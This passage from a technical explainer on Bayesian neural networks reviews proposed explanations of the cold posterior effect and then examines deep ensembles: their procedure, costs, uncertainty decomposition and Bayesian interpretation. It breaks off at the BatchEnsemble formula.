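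Other researchers had already cooled their posteriors, often without drawing attention to it. Wenzel and colleagues list four earlier papers that used small-batch samplers at temperatures of 1/5 or lower, in one case because of a programming mistake. Papers on variational inference had reduced the weight of the divergence from the prior, sometimes to as little as $10^{-5}$, which has a similar effect. Wenzel and colleagues knew of no published work in which a deep Bayesian network did well at $T=1$.

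The cold posterior effect is awkward because Bayesian averaging gives the best possible predictions, averaged over datasets, when the prior and likelihood generated the data. Wenzel and colleagues confirmed this on artificial data drawn from a small network with random weights, where $T=1$ was the best temperature. On real data, then, the prior, the likelihood or the computation must be at fault. If it is the prior or the likelihood, they asked, "what is the use of more accurate approximations?"

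They mainly suspected the prior. Deeper and wider networks needed lower temperatures, as one would expect if a poor prior had more influence in a larger network. But cooling still helped at every prior variance they tried, from 0.001 to 10, so rescaling the Gaussian prior did not solve the problem.

### Flipped and shifted copies

The CIFAR-10 runs used data augmentation that randomly flipped images and shifted them by up to four pixels each way at every step, allowing 162 versions of each image. Wenzel and colleagues also tried a run without augmentation, in which they replaced batch normalization as well. Batch normalization rescales each unit's values using the other images in the batch, so the likelihood of one image depends on the rest. Without either technique, accuracy was 87.8% at a temperature of about 0.02 and 87.1% at $T=1$, and the log predictive densities were practically equal.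 Wenzel and colleagues called the result "slightly inconclusive" and did not think that augmentation explained the cold posterior effect.

*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* reached the opposite conclusion with the same code. Izmailov and colleagues tested each normalization method with and without augmentation, running one chain for each combination.

| Normalization | Augmentation | Accuracy, $T=1$ | Accuracy, $T=0.1$ | Log predictive density, $T=1$ | Log predictive density, $T=0.1$ |
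|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | Yes | 87.5% | 91.1% | −0.376 | −0.282 |
| Filter response | Yes | 85.5% | 89.6% | −0.434 | −0.317 |
| Batch | No | 86.9% | 85.2% | −0.401 | −0.479 |
| Filter response | No | 84.3% | 80.8% | −0.471 | −0.574 |

Cooling the posterior raised accuracy by about four points with data augmentation and lowered it by between two and three and a half points without augmentation. Normalization did not change this pattern.

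They also ran HMC on the film reviews at six temperatures from 0.03 to 10. $T=1$ gave the best accuracy and log predictive density, and colder posteriors were only slightly better calibrated. Each temperature had a single chain of 40 samples, so this is weaker evidence than the main HMC experiment. They then ran Wenzel and colleagues' film-review code with its default settings and got 85.5% accuracy at $T=1$, compared with 81% in the original paper, so part of the effect on that task may have come from how the sampler was tuned.

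Turning off augmentation is not much of a remedy, however, because it lowers accuracy by four points. The best result in the table, 91.1%, needs both augmentation and cooling. A Bayesian treatment therefore has to define the likelihood of an augmented dataset.

In ordinary practice the network sees a fresh random version of each image at every step, while the software goes on scaling the loss for 50,000 examples. If $a_1(x),\dots,a_K(x)$ are the $K$ versions of an image, the log-likelihood for that image works out as

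$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p\big(y\mid a_k(x),w\big)$$

Each of the $K$ augmented versions of an image counts as $1/K$ of an observation. This weighting is appropriate if the network gives the same output for all $K$ versions, because they then carry no more information than one image. If the versions were as informative as separate photographs, the image should count as $K$ observations, which a temperature of $1/K$ would achieve. *How Tempering Fixes Data Augmentation in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022) treats the temperature as a correction to the effective size of the augmented dataset, and its analysis implies that networks whose outputs barely change under augmentation need less cooling.

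The formula also fails to define a probability distribution over labels. Suppose a network that classifies photographs as "cat" or "dog" gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 for one version of a photograph and 0.1 for the flipped version. The formula amounts to taking the geometric mean, which is $\sqrt{0.9\times0.1}=0.3$ for each label, so the probabilities sum to 0.6 instead of 1. In *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect*, Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues (2021) built models with proper likelihoods, for instance by averaging the network's probabilities over the versions, which gives 0.5 for each label here. Cooling still helped, and they conclude that the effect cannot be dismissed as an artefact of an invalid likelihood.

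These results are more compatible than they seem. Averaging the probabilities restores the missing 0.4, but each image still contributes one factor to the likelihood. If the problem is that augmented images carry more information than the likelihood accounts for, a proper average would not fix it. Wenzel and colleagues, however, had argued against adjusting the dataset size for augmentation, because the usual formula already corresponds to an exact posterior under a different prior. That is true, but they describe the result as in a sense vacuous, since reweighting the prior can produce any posterior.

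### Images on which the labellers agreed

People who build image datasets usually discard ambiguous pictures. Aitchison's *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (2020) showed that accounting for this can produce a cold likelihood without departing from Bayes' rule.

Suppose that $S$ people label each image independently, and that the image enters the dataset only if they all choose the same label. If the network's probability for label $y$ describes how one person would answer, then the probability that all $S$ choose it is

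$$\prod_{s=1}^{S}p(y\mid x,w)=p(y\mid x,w)^S$$

When $S$ labellers agree, the likelihood is raised to the power $S$, as it would be at a temperature of $1/S$ with the prior unchanged. If one network gives the chosen label a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.6, the likelihood ratio in favour of the first network is 1.5 with one labeller and $1.5^3$, or about 3.4, with three who agree.

The derivation also explains why the tempered probabilities of the labels add up to less than one, a problem Wenzel and colleagues had pointed out. At $T=1/3$, a network that gives "cat" 0.6 and "dog" 0.4 has tempered probabilities of 0.216 and 0.064, which leaves 0.72 unaccounted for. One could assign the remainder to an extra event that never happens, but Wenzel and colleagues considered it "entirely non-Bayesian" to put probability on something known to be impossible. In Aitchison's model, 0.72 is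 the probability that three labellers disagree and the dataset's makers throw the image away.

Aitchison's account matches a cold posterior only approximately, because the likelihood should also include the discarded images, which are unavailable in practice. On artificial data, the best temperature was near 1 when the test set included the discarded cases and the score accounted for them. It fell roughly as $1/S$ when the training and test data both contained only cases on which the labellers agreed. Part of the benefit of a cold posterior therefore comes from the test set, where high confidence is rarely penalized if the ambiguous images have been removed.

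Three experiments on real images support the theory. The first used Galaxy Zoo 2, in which about 50 volunteers classified each galaxy photograph. Aitchison compared 12,500 random galaxies with the 12,500 on which the volunteers agreed most. Cooling changed the test error and the log predictive density by a factor of about three on the agreed galaxies but by only about 20% on the random ones. The second experiment trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, each relabelled by about 50 people. Cooling helped a great deal when the network saw one label per image and far less when it saw all 50. Aitchison concedes that 50 labels make the likelihood 50 times stronger, which is much like cooling, but Bayes' rule requires using all the data. The third experiment replaced some labels with random ones, and with enough of them the benefit of cooling disappeared and then reversed.

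The theory does worse on the benchmarks it was meant to explain. The students who labelled CIFAR-10 were told to leave out doubtful images, and the dataset's creator checked every label, so the effective $S$ should be large. Yet Noci, Roth and colleagues reported in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) that $T=1$ was close to the best temperature on CIFAR-10 and on the SVHN house numbers when they trained on the full datasets without augmentation. They could produce the effect by curating data with trained networks as labellers, but only when they also filtered the test images. Curation can therefore cause a cold posterior effect, but it probably contributed little to the one that Wenzel and colleagues found.

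### A likelihood that expects wrong labels

The likelihood for classification has no adjustable noise level. *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* (Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues, 2022) argues that it therefore makes an implicit assumption about label noise, and that this assumption is badly wrong for clean datasets.

To see what the assumption is, ignore the prior on the weights and suppose that every set of class probabilities for an image is equally likely beforehand. One then observes one label. With $C$ classes, the expected probability of the observed label becomes $2/(C+1)$. For ten classes that is 18%, and for a hundred classes 2%, even though the label is almost certainly correct. A temperature applied to the likelihood changes the expected probability to

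$$\frac{1+1/T}{C+1/T}$$

| Temperature | 10 classes | 100 classes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.2% | 2.0% |
| 0.1 | 55.0% | 10.0% |
| 0.01 | 91.8% | 50.5% |

On this view, a cold posterior comes closer than the posterior at $T=1$ to what people believe about CIFAR-10, where nearly all the labels are right. Augmentation makes the mismatch at $T=1$ worse. If each of 162 versions of an image counts as 1/162 of an observation and the network can treat them as unrelated images, the expected probability in a ten-class task is 10.06% for each version, barely above the 10% of random guessing. The real prior on the weights ties the predictions for different images together, so a trained network can be far more confident than that. Kapoor and colleagues note that we understand very little about how strong this influence is.

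Kapoor and colleagues instead model the expected label noise explicitly with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities. Its parameter $\alpha$ is 1 when all sets are equally likely, and smaller values favour confident predictions. After one label, the expected probability of the labelled class is $(1+\alpha)/(1+C\alpha)$, where $C$ is the number of classes. For ten classes and $\alpha=0.01$, this is 91.8%, the same as with a temperature of 0.01, but the likelihood is the ordinary one. An approximate version of this model matched or beat tempered posteriors on image classification with data augmentation.

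Marek, Paige and Izmailov (2024), in *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?*, found a flaw in the claim that using a Dirichlet density to favor confident predictions only changes the prior. The density grows without limit as a predicted probability approaches 0 or 1. This is harmless for a distribution over probabilities, but a network can push its probabilities ever closer to 0 and 1 by increasing its weights, so the density's integral over the weights is infinite and no valid posterior exists. Kapoor and colleagues had avoided the problem with a Gaussian approximation. Marek and colleagues show that this approximation is equivalent to a valid prior together with an altered likelihood. In their tests, neither part alone matched a cold posterior.

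One way to repair the prior is to clip its density at a maximum value. With the clipped prior and the ordinary likelihood at $T=1$, a ResNet-20 nearly matched the accuracy of a cold posterior. The sampler had to start from an already trained network, because the prior can otherwise outweigh the data.

Marek and colleagues also explain why rescaling the Gaussian prior had not helped Wenzel and colleagues. A larger prior variance makes networks drawn from the prior more confident, but it had almost no effect on the confidence of posterior samples on the training images. That confidence was low for every posterior at $T=1$, while cold posteriors reached 99% even with priors whose networks gave each class about 10%.

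### Posteriors that underfit

According to the label-noise argument, the model assumes too much noise in the labels. Such a model underfits, because its posterior spreads over networks that give the training labels less probability than the best networks do. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024), a doctoral thesis, argues that a wrong prior or likelihood produces the cold posterior effect only when it makes the Bayes posterior underfit. This explains why misspecification can also call for a warm posterior, as in Grünwald and van Ommen's regression problem, where the ordinary posterior overfitted and needed a temperature above 1.

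The thesis also holds that a cold posterior is a genuine Bayesian posterior for a different likelihood and prior. The algebra for a classifier is short. Let $Z_i(w)=\sum_y p(y\mid x_i,w)^{1/T}$ be the total of the tempered probabilities for training image $i$. Then

$$\prod_i p(y_i\mid x_i,w)^{1/T}\,p(w)^{1/T}=\prod_i\frac{p(y_i\mid x_i,w)^{1/T}}{Z_i(w)}\;\times\;p(w)^{1/T}\prod_i Z_i(w)$$

The first product on the right is a proper likelihood because its probabilities add up to one. The rest is a prior that depends on the training images but not on their labels, and it gives much more weight to networks that make confident predictions. At $T=0.1$, each image on which a network is split evenly between two classes lowers the prior by a factor of 512, while a fully confident prediction leaves it unchanged. Choosing a temperature on held-out data is then much like choosing a noise variance in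 regression.

Noci and colleagues tested whether the prior causes the cold posterior effect. The prior has more influence when there is less data, so they trained on random subsets of SVHN, from 4,096 to 32,768 images, without augmentation and with the same number of sampler steps. Cooling had not helped on the full dataset, but it helped on the subsets, and most on the smallest. Curation can't explain this, because a random subset is labelled as carefully as the full dataset.

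The finding is also relevant to Aitchison's CIFAR-10 experiment, which used only 10,000 training images. Cooling may have helped there partly because it compensated for a prior that was too influential.

Results on a toy problem hint at what the prior does wrong. Noci and colleagues drew points from two clusters for which the best possible boundary is a straight line. With 32 points, the posterior at $T=1$ had a more complicated boundary between the classes than the cold one. A posterior can favour complicated functions and still underfit, because averaging many wiggly boundaries that disagree gives many points a probability near one half.

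Bayesian deep Q-learning can be used to test whether colder posteriors still do better without labellers, augmentation or classes. Van der Vaart and colleagues ran their agent on four small versions of Atari games at temperatures of 0, 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 and 1, with 50 runs of each. Lower temperatures gave better results, even on the game for which they had tuned the settings at $T=1$. They expected cooling to have a drawback that it lacks in classification, because an agent that understates its uncertainty may stop exploring too early. But on Deep Sea, a task designed to test exploration, a set of networks at $T=0$ also solved the problem more often than the posterior did.

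They suspect the Gaussian prior, which has lighter tails than the trained weights, and the Gaussian likelihood, which their statistical tests often rejected. When a game involves no chance and the strategy is fixed, the errors in the agent's estimates are not random, and a lower temperature compensates for the mistake of assuming noise.

### Errors in the computation

The remaining possible explanation is the sampler. Small-batch samplers spread their samples too widely, and a lower temperature would counteract this. Wenzel and colleagues tested this by comparing the random momentum in each of 132 groups of weights with its known distribution. Only two groups fell outside a 99% range, about as many as expected by chance. Without their improvements to the sampler, 51 did. On tiny networks, their sampler agreed closely with HMC. Cooling also helped at every batch size tested between 32 and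 256, including the larger ones, which add less noise.

Noci and colleagues acknowledge that none of this proves the sampler explored the larger network's weights properly. Work by Adlam, Snoek and Smith on Gaussian process regression, where the posterior has an exact formula, gives them a more decisive argument. Cooling improved predictions there when the model assumed too much noise, so the effect can occur without computational error.

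Computational error alone can also cause the effect. Odgers and colleagues studied mean-field inference in linear regression with the correct prior and likelihood. In this setting, changing the temperature multiplies every variance of the approximation by $T$ and leaves its mean unchanged. In the earlier example with two correlated weights, a temperature of 0.5 would correct the predictive variance for inputs like the training data, but inputs whose predictions depend on the difference between the weights would need a temperature of 100. In the example with 1,024 weights, the right temperature for inputs like the training data is about 0.011. The usual benchmarks test on inputs of this kind, so cooling improves their results.

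Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, directly compared the effects of the prior and the approximation method. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) without data augmentation. They tried four priors, a Gaussian and three with heavier tails, at temperatures from 1 down to $10^{-7}$, and ran every combination three times. Some of the methods fit a Gaussian to the posterior, including Blundell and colleagues' mean-field method, IVON, and the Laplace approximation, which centres a Gaussian on an already trained network and sets its width from the curvature of the loss. The others train several networks together and push their weights or outputs apart.

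The four priors gave almost identical curves for any one method, but the curves differed a great deal between methods. Cooling clearly improved the two mean-field methods and had mixed effects on the Laplace approximation. It mattered little for sets of networks that repel one another in weight space, and slightly more for sets that repel one another in their outputs. The mean-field methods were the least accurate even at their best temperatures, while the sets of networks often matched or beat ordinary training.

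The study shows that cooling can help without data augmentation if the approximation is crude. It is weaker evidence about the exact posterior, because Cheng and colleagues didn't include HMC or a small-batch sampler, kept the scale of each prior fixed, and selected their settings by accuracy. *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* found, with small-batch sampling, that heavy-tailed priors reduced the cold posterior effect in fully connected networks. But its mean-field experiments, like those of Cheng and colleagues, showed little sensitivity to the prior, perhaps because a mean-field approximation is too coarse for the prior's shape to show up in the results.

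### Which explanations survive, and what they mean for Bayes' rule

*A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) concluded that the effect still had no complete explanation, and a single one looks unlikely. Noci and colleagues produced the effect separately with augmentation, curation and small datasets, and described it as possibly "a symptom with many causes". Augmentation is the best explanation for the original CIFAR-10 result, because the effect went away without it, but it can't explain the results for the games or for mean-field inference. The label-noise and underfitting arguments are compatible with the augmentation explanation, since both describe how undercounting the images affects the fit. Approximation error is another cause wherever the method spreads its predictions too widely. Curation is the least convincing explanation for the standard benchmarks, although Aitchison's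 derivation is sound for datasets that really are filtered that way.

$T=1$ performed best on Wenzel and colleagues' artificial data, where the prior and likelihood were correct, so the effect does not show that Bayes' rule is wrong. Wilson and Izmailov argue that, because every realistic model is wrong somewhere, it would be surprising if $T=1$ were usually best. This is a fair defence of cooling, but it weakens the case for fully Bayesian training. Part of the method's appeal was that the prior and the data would determine the amount of uncertainty. If researchers have to set it by trying temperatures on held-out examples, a simpler method whose confidence they adjust in the same way becomes a natural competitor.

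The answer to Wenzel and colleagues' question about accurate approximations depends on the test data. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images without augmentation, HMC at $T=1$ beat a deep ensemble, so approximating the posterior accurately helped. It did not help on noisy test images. When Izmailov and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST and added noise to the test digits, HMC at $T=1$ lost accuracy much faster than ordinary training did, and HMC at $T=0.001$ closed the gap. One possible reason is that the posterior of the weights on always-black pixels is the prior, and cooling multiplies its variance by $T$. In the earlier example of a grey border, cooling to $T=0.001$ would reduce the unwanted variance from 5 to 0.005.

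At such low temperatures, the tempered distribution is far from the Bayesian posterior. Marek and colleagues point out that as $T$ approaches zero, the distribution shrinks to its separate peaks, and sampling from it amounts to training several networks in the ordinary way and averaging their predictions.

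## Deep ensembles

Many of the experiments so far have used deep ensembles as the benchmark. A cold posterior comes to resemble a deep ensemble as its temperature approaches zero. Engineers had long built ensembles to improve accuracy, but in 2016 a team at DeepMind proposed them as a simpler way to estimate uncertainty than Bayesian training.

### The procedure

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, gave a short recipe.

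1. Choose the number of networks, $M$. They recommend five as a default.
2. Give each network its own random starting weights and its own random order of the training data.
3. Train each network on the whole training set with an ordinary loss such as cross-entropy.
4. Average the predicted probabilities, counting every network equally:

$$\bar p(y\mid x)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}p(y\mid x,w_m)$$

Random initialization and data shuffling make the members of a deep ensemble differ enough. An older method, training each member on a random resample of the data, made the networks worse because a resample of the same size contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. The original deep ensembles method also had an optional step, training on inputs slightly altered to raise the loss, which helped on some datasets.

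For regression, each network outputs a mean $\mu_m$ and a noise variance $\sigma_m^2$ for every input. The ensemble's mean $\mu_*$ is the average of the members' means, and its variance is

$$\sigma_*^2=\frac1M\sum_m\sigma_m^2+\frac1M\sum_m(\mu_m-\mu_*)^2$$

If two networks predict 2 and 4, each with a variance of 1, the ensemble predicts 3 with a variance of 2. Half of that variance is the noise the networks predict in the outcome, and the other half comes from the difference between their predictions. Each network's predicted noise can change with the input, so the ensemble avoids the constant-noise assumption that distorted the posterior in Grünwald and van Ommen's regression. A Bayesian neural network could also use a likelihood with input-dependent noise.

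### Splitting the uncertainty

For classification, the entropy of the averaged prediction splits in a similar way:

$$H[\bar p]=\frac1M\sum_m H[p_m]+\frac1M\sum_m \mathrm{KL}(p_m\,\|\,\bar p)$$

This formula splits total uncertainty into an aleatoric and an epistemic part, as before, and measures the epistemic part by the members' disagreement, defined as their average KL divergence from the ensemble's prediction. It holds because $\mathrm{KL}(p_m\,\|\,\bar p)$ equals $-\sum_y p_m\log\bar p$ minus $H[p_m]$, and averaging the first term over the members gives $H[\bar p]$.

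Here are two photographs, each judged by an ensemble of two networks, with entropies in bits.

| Probability of "cat" from each network | Average | Total uncertainty | Members' average uncertainty | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.971 | 0.675 | 0.296 |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.971 | 0.971 | 0 |

The ensemble gives both photographs a 60% chance of showing a cat. Labeling the first one would probably improve the networks more, since at least one of them is wrong about it.

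Lakshminarayanan and colleagues checked whether an ensemble's members disagree more on unfamiliar inputs by training networks on handwritten digits and testing them on letters. The ensemble's total uncertainty on the letters rose as they added members, much faster than Monte Carlo dropout's did. The networks agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like a 1.

### What it costs

An ensemble of $M$ networks takes $M$ times the computation of one network to train, $M$ times the memory to store, and $M$ times the computation for each prediction. The members don't exchange information during training, so training them on $M$ machines takes no longer than training one network.

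Most of the benefit comes from the first few members. These are the results on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Networks | Accuracy | Log predictive density |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8% | −0.959 |
| 2 | 79.5% | −0.867 |
| 5 | 80.9% | −0.809 |
| 10 | 81.3% | −0.789 |

Two networks give about half of the improvement that an ensemble of ten gives over a single network, and five give nearly 90% of it. But a developer whose single training run already uses most of the budget cannot train even a second network.

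### Why ensembles became the standard comparison

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), a large study at Google, did much to establish ensembles. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues trained classifiers on images, newsgroup posts and 37 million online advertising records, then measured how well the predictions held up as the test inputs became less like the training data. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet they used 16 kinds of corruption at five strengths. The table gives the median over the corrupted test sets. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

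| Method | CIFAR-10, log predictive density | CIFAR-10, calibration error | ImageNet, log predictive density | ImageNet, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | −1.120 | 0.127 | −2.912 | 0.102 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | −0.771 | 0.034 | −3.046 | 0.043 |
| Mean-field variational inference | −0.823 | 0.064 | – | – |
| Ensemble of 10 | −0.653 | 0.037 | −2.446 | 0.032 |

"Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?" (Ovadia et al., 2019) reports that variational inference did not work well on ImageNet. Even for CIFAR-10, only some of the layers were made Bayesian. Dropout used 128 forward passes for each prediction, about 13 times as many as the deep ensemble.

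The ensemble did not do best on every dataset. On rotated and shifted handwritten digits, variational inference did best, though Ovadia and colleagues warn that rankings on that dataset don't carry over to others. On the advertising data, dropout gave better probabilities than the ensemble once the researchers scrambled more than 60% of the categorical features. The test also left out samplers such as SGLD, so it shows that ensembles beat the low-compute Bayesian approximations of 2019, but not how they compare with the exact posterior.

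One explanation, from *Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019), is that variational inference and dropout explore weights around one trained solution, while separate random starts lead to different solutions. The researchers trained networks from several starts, then sampled more networks from around a single solution, using dropout, Gaussians fitted to the end of the training path, and random steps that kept accuracy acceptable.

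Two networks trained from different starting weights gave different labels to many test images, so they had learned different functions. Their final weights were also almost perpendicular, but that alone is weak evidence, because swapping hidden units can move the weights a long way without changing the function. Networks from the neighbourhood of one solution made similar predictions even when their weights were far apart.

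The researchers also tested networks trained on CIFAR-10 on the house numbers of SVHN. They drew five networks by each method and summed each network's divergence from the average prediction. The total was 0.384 for independent starts, 0.153 for five points along one training run, and 0.034 for a Gaussian that treats the weights as independent. Methods that stay near one solution thus miss most of the disagreement on inputs unlike the training data, where it should be largest.

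Networks trained from independent starts still tend to get the same images wrong. If their mistakes were unrelated, two networks that are each 90% accurate on ten classes would disagree on 18.9% of images. Real pairs share mistakes, so they disagreed less than this kind of calculation predicts.

This is an argument against approximations with a single peak. A sampler that moved freely over the whole posterior would find the other solutions too. Fort and colleagues tried a sampler that raises and lowers its step size in cycles to escape each solution, but its networks were still more alike than independently trained ones.

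### The record in 2025 and 2026

In their July 2026 survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg still call ensembles the de facto gold standard. Citing earlier work, they note that an ensemble's advantage narrows once its members are individually well calibrated, and that common measures overstate its gains unless researchers correct every method's confidence at test time.

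Samplers that start from trained networks now compete with deep ensembles. On the aircraft-wing data, Sommer and Rügamer found that an ensemble needed 35 members to match one chain of 1,000 samples, and took longer to run. Their network had three layers of only 16 units. On image classifiers the samplers' lead is smaller, and the largest comparisons gave them more computation than the ensemble. I would therefore no longer call ensembles the best method for small tabular problems, but for large networks nobody has clearly beaten them with equal computation.

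### Whether an ensemble is Bayesian

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented their method as non-Bayesian. In their view, Bayesian averaging represents uncertainty about which single model is right, and this uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate. An ensemble keeps combining models even with more data, which can work better when no single model is right. In the earlier example, an equal mixture of two wrong cat networks predicted better than either alone, though ordinary training would not produce that mixture by itself.

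Wilson and Izmailov argue that the posterior predictive distribution is what matters to a Bayesian, and that the networks in an ensemble can stand in for samples from the posterior. With the usual priors, most of the posterior's probability lies near weight settings that fit the data well, and ordinary training finds such settings. Averaging the predictions of a few very different networks may therefore approximate the predictive distribution better than averaging those of many samples from one region. In the HMC experiments, the ensemble's predictions were closer to HMC's than mean-field inference's were, which supports this argument.

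But an ensemble, like short chains started from trained networks, has no mechanism that weights each region by its posterior probability. Suppose the posterior assigns 90% of its probability to a region whose networks give "cat" a probability of 0.9, and 10% to a region whose networks give 0.2. The posterior predictive probability is 0.83. If random starts lead to each region half the time, the ensemble's average instead approaches 0.55 as members are added.

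Wild and colleagues studied an idealised version of ensemble training with a fixed prior. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang, 2025) summarises their result as showing that ensembles are Bayesian only if the members train together, with an added loss term that pushes them apart. Sommer and Rügamer likewise accept ensembles as a valid approximation to the posterior only in special cases.

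### The correction for very wide networks

For infinitely wide networks trained with squared error, the mismatch has an exact form. He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, start from the fact that two different kernels govern such a network. Before training, its outputs follow a Gaussian process with the kernel $K$ from the discussion of infinite width. During training, changes in the outputs follow the neural tangent kernel

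$$\Theta(x,x')=\nabla_w f(x)\cdot\nabla_w f(x')$$

which measures how far a training step that changes the output at $x'$ also moves the output at $x$. In the infinite limit, $\Theta$ stays constant throughout training. If $X$ denotes the training inputs, $y$ their labels and $f_0$ the untrained network, then training ends at

$$f_\infty(x)=f_0(x)+\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\big(y-f_0(X)\big)$$

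The members of an ensemble differ only in $f_0$. The formula turns a function sampled from a prior into a sample from the matching posterior if the prior's kernel is $\Theta$ or a multiple of it. But the untrained networks are samples from a prior with kernel $K$, so the trained networks are generally not samples from any posterior.

An example with one training input and one test input shows the size of the discrepancy. Suppose that both outputs have variance 1 and covariance 0.5 under $K$, and that the corresponding values under $\Theta$ are 2 and 1.5. Training then moves the test output by $1.5/2=0.75$ times the correction at the training input.

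| Distribution of the test output | Variance |
|---|---|
| Posterior with kernel $K$ | 0.750 |
| Ordinary ensemble | 0.813 |
| Posterior with kernel $\Theta$ | 0.875 |

He and colleagues supply the missing randomness by adding to each network a random function that has covariance $\Theta-K$ and stays fixed during training. This covariance is the earlier layers' contribution to the tangent kernel, since the final layer's weights contribute exactly $K$. To compute the function, they draw a fresh set of random weights, set those of the final layer to zero, and take the dot product with the gradient of the output at the starting weights. This adds very little computation. Each trained member is then an exact sample from the posterior with kernel $\Theta$, assuming noiseless labels.

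They also proved that the order in the table holds in general, so the corrected ensemble is never less uncertain than the ordinary one. This should help when the test inputs differ from the training data. However, the usual Gaussian prior on the weights corresponds to $K$, not $\Theta$. The ordinary ensemble is already more uncertain than the posterior under that prior, and the correction widens the gap. The corrected ensemble therefore has a Bayesian interpretation only under a different prior, and only in a limit where the network no longer learns its own features.

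### A prior fitted to the data

The 2025 proof goes further and uses a prior chosen entirely from the data. This is empirical Bayes, which picks the prior that maximises the evidence $p(D)$ and then applies Bayes' rule as usual. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues allow any prior, and their argument has three steps.

1. The evidence is the likelihood averaged over the prior, so it can't exceed the highest likelihood that any setting of the weights achieves. A prior reaches that maximum only if it puts all its probability on the best-fitting settings.
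2. Under such a prior, every possible setting has the same likelihood. Bayes' rule then multiplies each prior probability by the same number, and the posterior equals the prior.
3. If each member of an ensemble reaches the highest likelihood, a distribution that gives each member probability $1/M$ is one of these best priors. It is also its own posterior, so averaging over the members gives the exact posterior predictive distribution.

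In the opening example, networks A, B and C had likelihoods of 0.08, 0.06 and 0.01, and equal priors gave an evidence of 0.05. Putting the whole prior on A raises the evidence to 0.08, the highest possible value. If B also had a likelihood of 0.08, every way of dividing the prior between A and B would also give 0.08.

The proof is sound, but a prior concentrated on a single best-fitting network also maximizes the marginal likelihood. By the same argument, ordinary training is empirical Bayes too, so the theorem is no reason to train five networks instead of one. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many priors reach this maximum and that the theorem doesn't determine which gives the best uncertainty estimates. They also grant that such priors may be too strong, since the data leave them unchanged.

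Members trained with weight decay or stopped early also do not meet the assumption that each member maximises the likelihood. If a classifier fits every training label, enlarging its weights can keep raising the likelihood, so a maximum may not exist unless something limits the size of the weights.

### Whether one larger network does as well

A developer could train one bigger network instead of an ensemble of four. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues argue in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022) that the bigger network gives the same benefits if it matches the ensemble's performance on ordinary test data.

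They measure the uncertainty of a prediction by $U=1-\sum_y p(y)^2$. Like entropy, $U$ is the sum of the members' average uncertainty and their disagreement, which here is the variance of their probabilities, summed over the classes. For the photograph that received 0.9 and 0.3, the average uncertainty is 0.30 and the disagreement is 0.18, for a total of 0.48. The variance is also the amount by which averaging improves the Brier score, the squared error of the predicted probabilities. The ensemble's Brier score is therefore 0.18 better than its members' average score, whatever the photograph shows.

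Ensemble members disagreed more on unfamiliar images than on ordinary test images. But when Abe and colleagues compared images on which the members were equally uncertain on average, the difference almost vanished. This held for ten kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. In these tests, disagreement added little information about an image's unfamiliarity beyond the individual networks' own uncertainty. In an example Abe and colleagues worked out, exact Bayesian inference did give extra variance on unfamiliar inputs after the same adjustment, so they conclude that ensemble members aren't true posterior samples. The unfamiliar images still showed objects from the known classes, so the result may not extend to inputs like house numbers.

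An ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks had nearly the same Brier scores as a single wider network, about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a newly collected version of its test set. Both improved on a single ResNet-18 for largely the same images. Their gains had a correlation of 0.81 on the original test set and 0.76 on the new one, about as high as one would expect between two ensembles of equal quality.

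Across many architectures, a network's accuracy on ordinary images almost determines its accuracy on images from a shifted distribution. Ensembles followed the same relationship as single networks, even when their members had different architectures.

The claim of Abe and colleagues covers only large networks that match the ensemble on ordinary data. Enlarging a network doesn't guarantee such a match, so the claim can be consistent with an experiment by Ovadia and colleagues, who doubled the number of filters in their single networks and got no better accuracy or calibration under medium or heavy corruption. Abe and colleagues grant that finding a matching network can be hard, whereas ensembling improves performance reliably. The choice between a larger network and an ensemble then depends mainly on the computing budget.

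### Disagreement in large networks

Ensemble members may also disagree less as they get larger. Gillis and Trappenberg describe work by Kirsch (2025) in which a large network itself behaves like an ensemble, so an ensemble of large networks is an "ensemble of ensembles" whose members end up nearly alike.

If two large networks each internally averaged the two judgements of the first photograph, 0.9 and 0.3, both would report 0.6. The total uncertainty would still be 0.971 bits, but the disagreement would fall from 0.296 to zero, and under the formula, all of the uncertainty would count as noise in the outcome. The averaged prediction would be just as good, but someone who used disagreement to decide which images to label next would be misled.

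The size of the effect depends on how much averaging each network does internally. If each network behaves like the mean of $k$ independent predictors, the variance between networks is $1/k$ of the variance between predictors. With $k=16$, the standard deviation between networks would be a quarter of that between predictors.

### Ensembles that share weights

Several methods try to reduce the cost by letting the members share most of their weights. BatchEnsemble keeps one weight matrix $W$ per layer and gives each member two short vectors, $r_m$ and $s_m$, that rescale its rows and columns:

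$$W_m=W\odot(r_ms_m^\top)$$

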